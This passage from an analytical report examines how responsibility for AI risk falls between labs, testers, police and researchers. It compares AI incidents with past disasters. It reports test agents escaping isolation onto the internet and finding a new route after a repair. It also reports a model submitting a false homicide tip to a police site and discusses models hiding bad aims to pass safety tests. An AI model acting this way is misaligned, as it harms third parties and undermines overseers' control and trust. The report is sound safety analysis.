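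The revised view is better supported than the July account, which relied largely on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Irregular and Anthropic are still responsible for the operational mistake, because none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated. As with OpenAI's server, a group that looked for only one kind of cause would have fixed only part of the problem. Anthropic has also given METR wider access than OpenAI did, including to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

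Anthropic now asks any organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of practices. Testers should verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, state what is off limits, and monitor each run as it happens. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on limits, stop conditions and incident notices with outside testers. These measures would assign responsibility for the check that nobody owned in the spring. But each laboratory is writing its own rules, so a tester with four customers may have to follow four different sets.

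### The false murder tip

The Philadelphia Police Department runs PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where anyone can submit information about open homicide cases. On 18 July 2026 the site received a tip from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders on the site.

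The instruction caused trouble because it was so broad. On many web pages an invented task does no harm, such as finding a shop's opening hours, but on a page that asks for evidence about a murder, the obvious task is to submit evidence. Nobody had asked the owners of these randomly chosen sites for permission, and the police had no way of knowing that the tip came from an AI test.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action by its models. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, Anthropic thinks that instructions clearly stating the target, the permitted actions and the limits might have prevented some of the failures. But it also points out that people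 give models ambiguous tasks every day, so clear instructions cannot be the only protection. This is a fair point, because an employee told to practise filling in forms would be expected not to interfere with a murder inquiry.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The company's description of its monitoring in August probably explains much of the delay. Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of test records after the fact, and watched only some high-risk tests in real time. A model filling in a web form would not have looked high-risk. By September, Anthropic had searched about 481 million records, including many from ordinary tests, but it was looking for incidents as serious as the break-ins, so a false tip could easily have seemed minor.

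The tip mattered more to the police than to Anthropic. The police had marked it as spam, but they still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). They also objected that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Anthropic described the practical impact of all the incidents in its report as minimal. These assessments can both be accurate, since Anthropic was comparing the tip with break-ins, while the police were comparing it with the tips their detectives need.

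The tip is a weak example of a boundary failure, because one company wrote the instruction and ran the model. The delay is a better example, because only Anthropic could see where the tip had come from and only the police could say how much it mattered. Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved in the cases it found and briefed the White House. It also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

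### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people, six of them under 14, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then took her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

Anthropic and Irregular did not know what was happening during their tests, whereas OpenAI's staff saw the warning and decided how to respond. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the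 threshold for a referral.

The reviewers disagreed. Some employees thought the messages, which described scenarios of gun violence, pointed to a real danger and urged the company to alert the Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, an opinion piece for a Canadian internet-law clinic. OpenAI therefore had a working detector, people assigned to judge the case, a written test and someone with the authority to decide, so most of the failures in the six mechanisms were absent. The warning stopped because, under the rule, the people who had it were not supposed to pass it on.

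Even careful reviewers could not have applied that rule reliably, because whether a plan is credible and imminent depends on things a chatbot company usually can't see, such as whether the person has a gun or has frightened people before. The police may be able to find out, but they had no reason to look until somebody gave them the name. The CIA officer who promised in 2000 to involve the FBI once something pointed to a crime had set a similar test. In both cases, the side with only part of the information had to decide whether to ask the other side for the rest.

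OpenAI has since relaxed the rule. O'Leary wrote that the company had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago" to refine its criteria, which now allow for a user who poses a risk of imminent violence without discussing a target, means or timing. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police under the new criteria. She gave no exact date for the change, but several months before 26 February was probably before the shooting. If so, there was a period before the shooting when the account met the criteria for referral, but OpenAI had already closed it. Her letter does not mention any review of old cases under the new rules. Such a review would have taken staff time and meant reading more private conversations, but only for accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violent content.

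The attacker had also opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police released her name.

OpenAI also seems to have had no ready contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the force investigating the shooting. On 11 February, its representatives met a British Columbia official to discuss a possible Canadian office, a meeting arranged weeks before. The next day they asked the province for the RCMP's contact details, according to the province's account in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026). The province said that OpenAI told no member of the government that it might have evidence. OpenAI has since promised to set up direct points of contact with the Canadian police.

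It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI had the chance to notify the authorities and potentially prevent it. A referral would have given the police a name and some disturbing messages eight months beforehand. They might have visited, found grounds to act and changed the outcome, or they might have found nothing they could legally do. The messages may have been no worse than thousands of others.

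### What a lower threshold does

The numbers below are invented, because OpenAI's letter did not say how many accounts its reviewers consider or refer. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and 10 of the users will later attack someone. The reviewers rank the accounts by how dangerous they seem, and the company refers every account above a chosen cutoff.

| Invented threshold | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Future attackers missed | False alarms |
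|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 3 | 7 | 97 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 7 | 3 | 993 |
| Loose | 5,000 | 9 | 1 | 4,991 |

Moving from the strict line to the middle one catches four more attackers and adds 896 false alarms, or 224 per extra attacker. Moving from the middle line to the loose one catches two more and adds 3,998 false alarms, or 1,999 per extra attacker. This ratio rises because attackers are very rare and the reviewers have already ranked the most obvious ones near the top.

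At 10 hours for each referral, the strict threshold would take 1,000 hours of police time a year and the loose one 50,000. With so many referrals, the police would probably spend less time on each name, so they would close the files on some of the nine attackers in the loose row after only a brief look. Referring an attacker therefore doesn't always prevent the attack, and past some point a lower threshold could even make the police less likely to stop anyone.

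Better judgement can help more than a different line. Suppose a second group of experts with more information examined the 1,000 accounts in the middle row, cleared nine in ten of the false alarms and mistakenly cleared one of the seven attackers. The police would then receive about 105 names, including six future attackers. That is roughly the same workload as under the strict line, with twice as many attackers found. Canadian officials reportedly discussed a similar arrangement with OpenAI after the shooting, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to refer them to the police.

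### The case for privacy

In the middle row, 993 people who were never going to hurt anyone come to police attention because of something they typed. Some were writing crime fiction, some were angry, and some were ill. O'Leary gave the privacy of most users as a reason for caution, which is a serious reason even though it also suits the company. A police visit can frighten a person in distress or go badly wrong, and it may leave a record that lasts for years.

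Laura Huey, a sociologist at Western University in Ontario, told Global News that people now use these apps for things like psychological counselling. Someone who fears that sharing a dark thought will bring the police may stop confiding in anyone. Neither the chatbot nor the reviewers would then have the chance to direct that person to a helpline. A low threshold for reporting users to police could therefore make some dangerous people harder to find, though there are no figures on how many. Huey also said that the companies making these decisions have commercial interests to protect, and that clearer national rules might be needed.

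The privacy argument is strongest against a loose threshold and against wider scanning of everybody's conversations. It is weaker against referring the account in Tumbler Ridge, because most of the intrusion had already happened: software had flagged the messages, and staff had read and argued over them. The remaining question was whether somebody with more information should look at them. Referring a short list of disputed cases would have intruded on privacy far less than lowering the threshold for all cases.

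Giansante argues that the company should not be the one to decide whether to report a user. Canada had no law that clearly required an AI company to report a dangerous user, whereas banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals must report a patient when they have reason to believe that the patient poses a serious threat. The comparison supports a legal duty, but OpenAI's reviewers would still have to judge what counts as a serious threat. Doctors make the same judgement, usually about a patient they have met. A law would let the public decide the wording of the rule and would penalize companies that ignored it. If it penalized only failures to report, a cautious company would refer almost everyone, leaving the police with the caseload in the bottom row of the table.

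## Who covers what among alignment, security and policy researchers

Some people who work on AI risk suspect that their field has the same weakness that companies, testers and police showed in 2025 and 2026. They worry that alignment, security and policy groups each leave certain risks to another group that isn't working on them. For example, policy researchers might propose a law requiring developers to test models before release because they assume alignment researchers have tests that work, while alignment researchers might publish rough tests without expecting anyone to base a law on them.

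One group could neglect a risk because it wrongly believes another group is handling it. The best evidence of this would be a survey that asked people in all three groups who handles each risk on a list, then compared their answers with the work each group does. Nobody appears to have published one. A laboratory's safety document would also be direct evidence if its case relied on another group's work, as Boeing's hazard analysis relied on pilots. So would a company's list of risks that named no owner for some of them. Co-authorship studies are only indirect evidence, because they can show that people work apart but not what they assume about one another.

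### Whom experts hold responsible

The closest thing to such a survey is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, grouped as one actor, received a median of 4 or 5 for most risks.

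Most of the risks therefore have two parties with high responsibility. One expert gave governance actors extreme responsibility, "even more than private companies". Another held developers primarily responsible because they decide a model's design. If officials and laboratories each thought the other should lead, both might wait.

But the experts were judging who ought to act, so their ratings do not show whether anyone is waiting for someone else to do it. Two parties can be responsible for different parts of one risk, as a driver and a road engineer are for road safety. The study also treats each developer as a single actor, so it cannot show whether a laboratory's alignment team is counting on its security team to handle a risk.

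In *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of the 24 risks. Companies were no more likely to mention a risk when experts had held their kind of company most responsible for it. Developers of general-purpose models mentioned discrimination 85 per cent of the time and misalignment 15 per cent of the time. Only two of the 100 largest companies mentioned misalignment. Experts gave companies that use AI in their products and operations their highest responsibility rating for dangers from interactions between AI agents, but only about 1 per cent of those companies mentioned these dangers.

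The sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because their shares were not publicly traded, so it provides little evidence about the companies that do the most alignment work. A company's silence about a risk is also weak evidence that it wrongly trusts others to handle it. The researchers estimate that 62 per cent of the 1,000 largest companies mentioned none of the 24 risks, which looks more like a general habit of not discussing AI risk than a belief that somebody else is handling a particular one.

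### Who writes papers with whom

The largest study of divisions among researchers concerns a related split, between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers work mainly on keeping powerful systems under control, and ethics researchers on present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, selected 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

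That figure probably overstates the divide. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, so the method tends to give them the same label whatever their interests. The network also looks less split by other measures. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher. That is below the 21.5 per cent expected with random labels, so there is some separation, but it is above the 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people link the camps. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, but the share with random labels was 52.9 per cent.

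Roytburg and Miller's study shows that neighbouring research communities can grow apart, but it does not measure the divide between alignment, security and policy. They counted papers on AI governance as ethics, and told the language model that sorted the papers to reject work on traditional cybersecurity. They also left out preprints and company reports, where a good deal of alignment research first appears.

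Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the same split in 3,555 papers, including preprints. They had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. Based on these scores, 95.4 per cent of the papers fell into a category they call disengagement. Ordinary specialization would produce much of this, since a researcher measuring bias in hiring software has little reason to discuss loss of control.

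Another of their categories, "compartmentalized coexistence", is closer to the suspicion about AI risk work. In it, two groups politely divide the labour, with one taking fairness and the other alignment, and never discuss how their parts interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put 72 papers, about 2 per cent, in this category, and warn that issues lying where the fields meet can "fall through the cracks". The warning is plausible, but the count of papers does not show that any particular issue has been lost.

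### Where safety ends and security begins

Definitions could leave a gap between alignment and security even if researchers in the two fields got on well. Lin and colleagues limit safety to unintended harm and define security as resistance to attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a convincing scam letter intends harm but may not be attacking the chatbot. Read strictly, neither definition covers this case. Lin and colleagues say that misuse often lies where the two fields meet.

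Laboratories do work on misuse, however. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists "Safeguards" as a separate area of work alongside security, alignment and policy. The company's planned protections against misuse include filters on dangerous requests and rewards for people who find ways around them. The omission of a problem from researchers' definitions is therefore poor evidence that laboratories neglect it.

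A difference in method may matter more. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that security analysts build threat models, which describe what outsiders might do to a system worth protecting. Safety analysts instead examine the harm the system could do. OpenAI's test agents were hard to place partly because the company needed both kinds of analysis, to protect its models from outsiders and to keep them from harming outsiders. The paper argues that a safety analysis can often include a threat model by treating a threat as one kind of hazard, but somebody still has to do the combined analysis.

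A systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines and campaigns about extinction risk from AI thinks the AI and traditional safety communities are drifting apart. The engineer found AI organizations sceptical that methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power would apply to their models, while many traditional safety professionals refused to treat AI risk as a problem. A security specialist at a software company recalls believing that safety work had to happen at the laboratories that build models, until incidents involving products built on those models changed that view.

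The security specialist's account is more useful than the engineer's because it is a first-hand report of leaving a risk to someone else. The engineer describes people who doubted one another's methods, not people who trusted one another to cover a risk. Both accounts are personal impressions, and both writers were arguing for more people in their own line of work.

### What two laboratories' policies rely on

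Most large AI laboratories publish policies on how they will handle the most serious risks. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) mainly criticizes these policies for concentrating on prevention and neglecting what several organizations would have to do together if prevention failed. The policies contain clear triggers, such as a level of ability at which a company must add protections, but each covers one company and one type of hazard at a time.

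Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but cannot improve itself further, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Cloud companies, rival laboratories and governments might all have to act. They would be discussing their plans in the middle of a crisis, either for the first time or without knowing how the others make decisions. Mengesha suggests that a public authority collect their plans in advance.

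Incentives are the main cause in this account, because a company that prepares for a joint response pays the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone. This differs from the suspicion that groups wrongly believe a risk is covered, since a company could know that nobody was preparing a joint response and still decide not to pay for one.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 fits Mengesha's explanation better than the suspicion. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry measures on its own. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Saeri and colleagues describe binding regulation so far as a patchwork, so part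 of the risk depends on outside bodies that may lack the power to make those decisions. Anthropic is open about this dependence, whereas Boeing never tested its assumption about pilots under realistic conditions.

Another passage makes security work depend on policy. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends protection against the strongest plausible thieves who are not bound by a credible safety regime for the industry. Companies within such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats, so if policy specialists succeeded in creating one, security specialists could prepare for fewer attackers. A security team that relaxed too early would leave the models underprotected, but the condition is in writing, so the team can check whether the regime exists.

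Anthropic's internal plans are less divided by hazard than Mengesha's criticism suggests. Before its models can do the work of its own researchers, Anthropic wants to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, training that departs from its published principles, and worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". One search could cover both an employee who steals a model's weights and a model that copies them out, avoiding the dispute over whether the second is an alignment or a security problem. These are still plans, and Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap public goals rather than hard commitments.

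Mengesha's criticism is too broad in one respect, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on what happens after an incident, including how staff detect and investigate it and when they report it to the authorities. But this is a plan for one company's response, and Mengesha is concerned with how several companies would act together.

The framework also mentions separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, and some of the company's test agents had reached the internet by 26 May. Having both plans evidently did not ensure that staff looked into the agents' behaviour in early July as well as repairing the server.

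OpenAI writes that many manipulation risks, such as campaigns to sway public opinion, are best handled by monitoring after release rather than by testing beforehand, and that its approach is still at an early stage. Its testers can therefore leave much of this risk to the staff who monitor how customers use the models. This is sensible because the harm from such a campaign depends on who runs it and whom it reaches. It would become a boundary failure if the monitoring staff did not know how much the testers were leaving to them, and a public document cannot show whether they know.

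In the clearest recent case of one group wrongly relying on another, Anthropic trusted Irregular to isolate its hacking tests. Because this was between a laboratory and its supplier, it does not show that alignment researchers in general misjudge what security researchers do.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Extra alignment techniques, like extra people checking the same design, add little if they all fail in the same circumstances. Many people hope that if every group adds its own layer of protection, one layer will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examined whether this is true within alignment research.

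Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven safety techniques. The conditions include a sudden jump in ability, a model that pretends to share its trainers' goals, several models colluding, and safety measures so burdensome that companies are tempted to skip them. The numbers below come from the paper's summary of this comparison.

| Technique | Basic idea | Conditions that threaten it, out of seven | Unclear |
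|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust a model's internal patterns for ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
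| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the results | 2 | 0 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. But the same five conditions could undermine all three, so a laboratory that used them together would have less protection than it would from three techniques with different weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but they would probably cost more or produce less capable systems, so competing companies have a reason to avoid them.

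Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because only one condition threatens both. A model may apply what it learned in training to new situations in dangerous ways, which threatens six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai recommend more work on combining debate with representation engineering, though they knew of no highly capable general model that had been trained with debate.

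Two researchers made these ratings by judgement and call their analysis exploratory. The table counts every condition equally, although some may be much more likely than others. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, its summary says iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, while its discussion says it may be prone to both. The overlap among the three cheap techniques is easier to believe than the exact counts, because all three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities and depend on someone being able to judge its answers.

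Dung and Mai leave monitoring, safety tests and governance out of their analysis, and consider these approaches promising partly because they differ from the techniques in the table. Their paper therefore does not show that alignment, security and policy protections would fail together.

Protections from different groups could fail together. A model that hides its aims could survive alignment training and then pass the tests that a regulator relies on. Suppose training leaves 10 models in every 100 with bad aims, and tests before release normally catch nine of those ten, so one gets through. If five of the ten behave well whenever somebody tests them, and the tests still catch most of the other five, then five or six get through instead of one. The regulator's check would be much weaker than it looked, even though its staff had done nothing wrong. Anthropic raises a related danger, that capable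 AI systems could manipulate the evidence people use to judge their safety.

Security measures are a better candidate for an independent layer, because isolating a model from the internet does not depend on its honesty in the same way. Whether they work still depends on how hard the model tries to get out, as OpenAI found in July.

### The case for separate specialists

Some people move between these groups. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, who led the original paper on debate, joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Among authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's data, 51 per cent used keywords from both safety and ethics. Each large laboratory also employs people from all three groups under one chief executive.

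Researchers have also tried to write shared agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups some of its priorities by risk instead of by profession. To prevent the misuse of AI for hacking, it recommends harder tests of models' abilities, tools to fix software faster, monitoring of groups of agents and shared reporting of serious incidents. Alignment, security and policy researchers can all work from this list, but it does not make any of them responsible for the work.

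Some gaps have a more ordinary explanation than mistaken trust. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum report in which 66 per cent of organizations expected AI to significantly affect cybersecurity within a year, but only 37 per cent had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. Many of these organizations expected the problem but had not yet dealt with it, perhaps because they lacked money, time or skilled staff. If so, telling them who else was working on the risk would not help much.

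Specialists may do better work by keeping some distance. Air traffic controllers divide the sky safely, though their sectors interact much less than the parts of an AI laboratory do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more work on shared problems, but think merging whole communities may be undesirable because separate groups can pursue different ideas. Separation may also help checkers who rely on different evidence. A security specialist who does not share alignment researchers' assumptions is more likely to notice when an assumption is wrong, provided someone has asked the specialist to look.

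## What the cases share and where AI differs

There is little direct evidence that alignment, security and policy groups wrongly rely on one another, so most evidence of the danger comes from disasters in other fields and a few AI incidents. The table below sets ten cases against the six mechanisms. "Documented" means that investigators, or the organization itself, described the mechanism. "Arguable" means that the facts fit but the accounts conflict or leave out people's reasons. "Absent" means that the published accounts give no clear sign of it.

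| Case | Information not passed on | Information shared but unowned | Warning in the wrong category | Untested assumption about another group | Checking relaxed because others check | No clear right to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 hijackers | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Arguable | Arguable |
| Flight 253, 2009 | Arguable | Documented | Arguable | Absent | Arguable | Absent |
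| Challenger | Documented | Absent | Documented | Arguable | Arguable | Absent |
| Columbia | Documented | Arguable | Documented | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Documented | Absent | Documented | Documented | Documented | Absent |
| Grenfell Tower | Arguable | Absent | Absent | Documented | Arguable | Absent |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Documented | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
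| Irregular's tests | Arguable | Absent | Absent | Documented | Arguable | Absent |
| Philadelphia murder tip | Documented | Absent | Arguable | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Tumbler Ridge | Documented | Absent | Arguable | Absent | Absent | Absent |

A careful reader could set several of these marks one step higher or lower. For instance, the White House and the Senate committee disagreed about how much poor information sharing explained the failure to detect the 2009 plot.

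Information not passed on is the most common mechanism, documented in seven cases and arguable in the other three. Its frequency is less informative than it looks, because after almost any disaster investigators can find someone who lacked a fact that someone else had. Untested assumptions about another group are more informative, because they appear in intelligence work, aviation, construction and AI testing. Only these two mechanisms are documented in both the older cases and the AI cases.

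No mechanism appears only in the AI cases. Unowned information, wrong categories and relaxed checking are documented only in the older cases, but this is probably because the evidence on those cases is better. Official investigators studied all six older cases with wide access to records and witnesses, whereas companies supplied much of what outsiders know about the AI cases. Fourteen of the 36 marks for the older cases are "documented", against four of the 24 for AI. OpenAI's row has five "arguable" marks, largely because the company has not explained its employees' decisions.

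The lack of a clear right to stop is not firmly documented in any of these cases. Somebody had the power to halt Challenger's launch, ground the MAX or reject the plans for Grenfell, but those people did not know enough or were not convinced. Before September 2001, the agencies mainly lacked an owner for the case. The best candidate for an unclear right to stop is OpenAI's decision of 27 June, when on-call staff only "advised" that the run could continue.

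The Philadelphia tip fits worst, since a single company was responsible for it. Tumbler Ridge resembles it but is closer to a boundary failure, because judging the danger needed both the company and the police. There, as in the CIA's dealings with the FBI in January 2000 and among Boeing's authorised representatives, a rule or informal test let people keep a warning inside their own organization. Among the six mechanisms, all of these fall under "information not passed on", as does Dwight's forgotten draft. A better filing system might have saved the draft, but it would not have changed the rules.

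### A hazard that acts

Unlike a damaged O-ring, AI agents can look for a way around a repair. OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet within about a day of the restart. This makes boundary failures more likely, because one group's repair can move the problem into another group's area before anyone has warned that group.

The engineering lessons apply less well to AI. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, point out that inspectors can measure the erosion on an O-ring, whereas people often cannot tell whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. The intelligence cases are a closer match because al Qaeda, like an AI system, could adapt, as it did when its operatives failed to enter the country. AI investigators also have an advantage over intelligence analysts, because they can rerun a model with altered evidence,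 as Anthropic did.

### Events that run in hours

NASA and Thiokol had more than eight years to act on the booster joint. OpenAI's staff had weeks to act, and its agents needed only minutes to obtain confidential data. Speed makes boundary failures more likely because people have less time to find out who is responsible for a problem, and sending a warning up through four levels of review is of little use when the event lasts minutes.

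People responded much more slowly, however. The first signs at OpenAI and the open connection at Irregular went unaddressed for weeks or months, so lessons about following up old warnings still apply.

### No settled regulator and no common chief

The CIA and the FBI both answered to the president, and one administrator ran all of NASA, but AI risk work has no common chief. The lack of a common chief is probably a less important cause of failure than it seems, because having one did not prevent the failures at the CIA and the FBI, at NASA or inside OpenAI.

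The lack of a common authority matters more after a failure. The 2004 reforms came from a Congress that could reorganize every agency involved, and the Columbia board addressed its recommendations to one organization. Lessons that someone must impose are less useful where no one has the power to do so. Barkett and colleagues also note that laboratories write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, and compare this with Boeing's employees certifying the MAX for the FAA. The comparison may understate the problem in AI, since the FAA had long-established rules to delegate, whereas Barkett and colleagues call AI's governance embryonic. They argue that each year of progress widens the gap between what laboratories can assess and what any outside body can. Outsiders who cannot check a laboratory's work have to assume that it is sound, which makes untested assumptions more likely.

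### Commercial secrecy

The wall between intelligence and criminal work was partly a matter of law, so Congress could remove some of it. Commercial secrecy rests on contracts, rivalry and reputation. A company can give it up at any time but usually gains by keeping it. This secrecy makes failures between companies more likely, as when Irregular would not say in August whether other clients were affected, but it does not stop colleagues in one laboratory from talking. Boeing's 2013 plan to play down MCAS and Arconic's hidden fire tests are better precedents for it than the intelligence wall, because both companies had products to sell.

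Unlike Boeing, several AI laboratories are among the most prominent public commentators on the risks they create, which is encouraging. Barkett and colleagues describe this commentary as part of some laboratories' commercial identity. But a company's public discussion of AI risk in general is a poor guide to whether it will promptly report a particular embarrassing incident.

### The war in Nepal

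People who study disasters know how each one ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Fischhoff published the classic experiment on this effect in 1975, and it is reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). The experiment grew partly out of Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, according to Fischhoff's *Judgment and Decision Making*.

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the mountains, while the British were used to fighting on plains. One group of 20 read only the passage. Four other groups also read a last sentence saying how the war ended, with a different outcome for each group, so three of them read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage.

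| Outcome | Average estimate from students who read no outcome | Average estimate from students who read that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the test with other students and three other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta. Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated likelihood in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts students considered important. Those who read of a British victory, for example, gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after severe setbacks.

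Trying to ignore the outcome helped little. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they had not known what happened, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Others, asked to guess the answers of students who had read no outcome, overestimated by 8.7 points. Their task was close to what an inquiry does when it judges an official.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of repeated studies, lists three. Chen and colleagues found the effect in 2021 with 890 participants, but Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than textbooks suggest.

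Even at full strength, a hindsight shift of about ten points could tip a close judgement but could not make a remote possibility look obvious. The safest evidence is what people wrote down before the harm, such as Dwight's draft, Boisjoly's 1985 memo and the 2012 simulator result that Boeing did not disclose. Hindsight is more likely to distort judgements that someone should have seen the importance of a fact, such as those about the March 2000 cable on Hazmi's flight and the messages that an OpenAI team saw in late May.

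Hindsight also affects which evidence investigators collect. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, writes that the Rogers Commission had only three months, so it relied on staff who conducted 160 interviews and then recommended witnesses. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference before the launch, the commission called the seven who opposed launching and none of those who favoured it. One member was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but NASA's engineers routinely used that phrase for other parts of the shuttle too. Vaughan concludes that haste and divided labour misled the commission much as they had misled NASA. The popular story of wise engineers and reckless managers is therefore less reliable, although it is still true that nobody told Aldrich about the engineers' objections.

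### Organizations with the same gaps and no disaster

All ten cases are in the table because something went wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow warns that investigators who find two conditions present after an accident blame those conditions, while nobody inspects the plants that had both and no accident. His example in *Accidents, Normal* is Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands in 1984. Hundreds of chemical plants had the same catastrophic potential for decades, but only Bhopal had a disaster on that scale. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad if the wind, the warning time or the number of people nearby had been different.

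Studying only disasters can't show whether an unowned risk makes them more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 organizations run dangerous technology, ten have a disaster, and investigators find an unowned risk in nine of the ten. If 891 of the other 990 also have an unowned risk, the disaster rate is 1 in 100 both with one (9 of 900) and without (1 of 100), so the unowned risk makes no difference. If only 91 of the 990 have one, the rate is 9 in 100 with it and 1 in 900 without, so the unowned risk makes a disaster 81 times as likely.

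The people on the teleconference before Challenger made a version of this mistake when they left the undamaged flights out of their comparison.

No such full set exists for AI laboratories, and it would be hard to collect. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. A laboratory with no known incidents may therefore be careful, or its staff may not be reporting them. Barkett and colleagues, who chose their cases for the quality of the records, admit that such cases cannot show how often these patterns end in failure. They suggest tracking how companies revise their safety policies, a test that does not require a disaster. Revisions that follow new safety findings would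 point to learning, while those that follow a rival's moves would point to drift.

The table is therefore good evidence that the mechanisms exist and can contribute to harm, but it provides no evidence of how much they raise the risk.

### Vaughan's case for analogy

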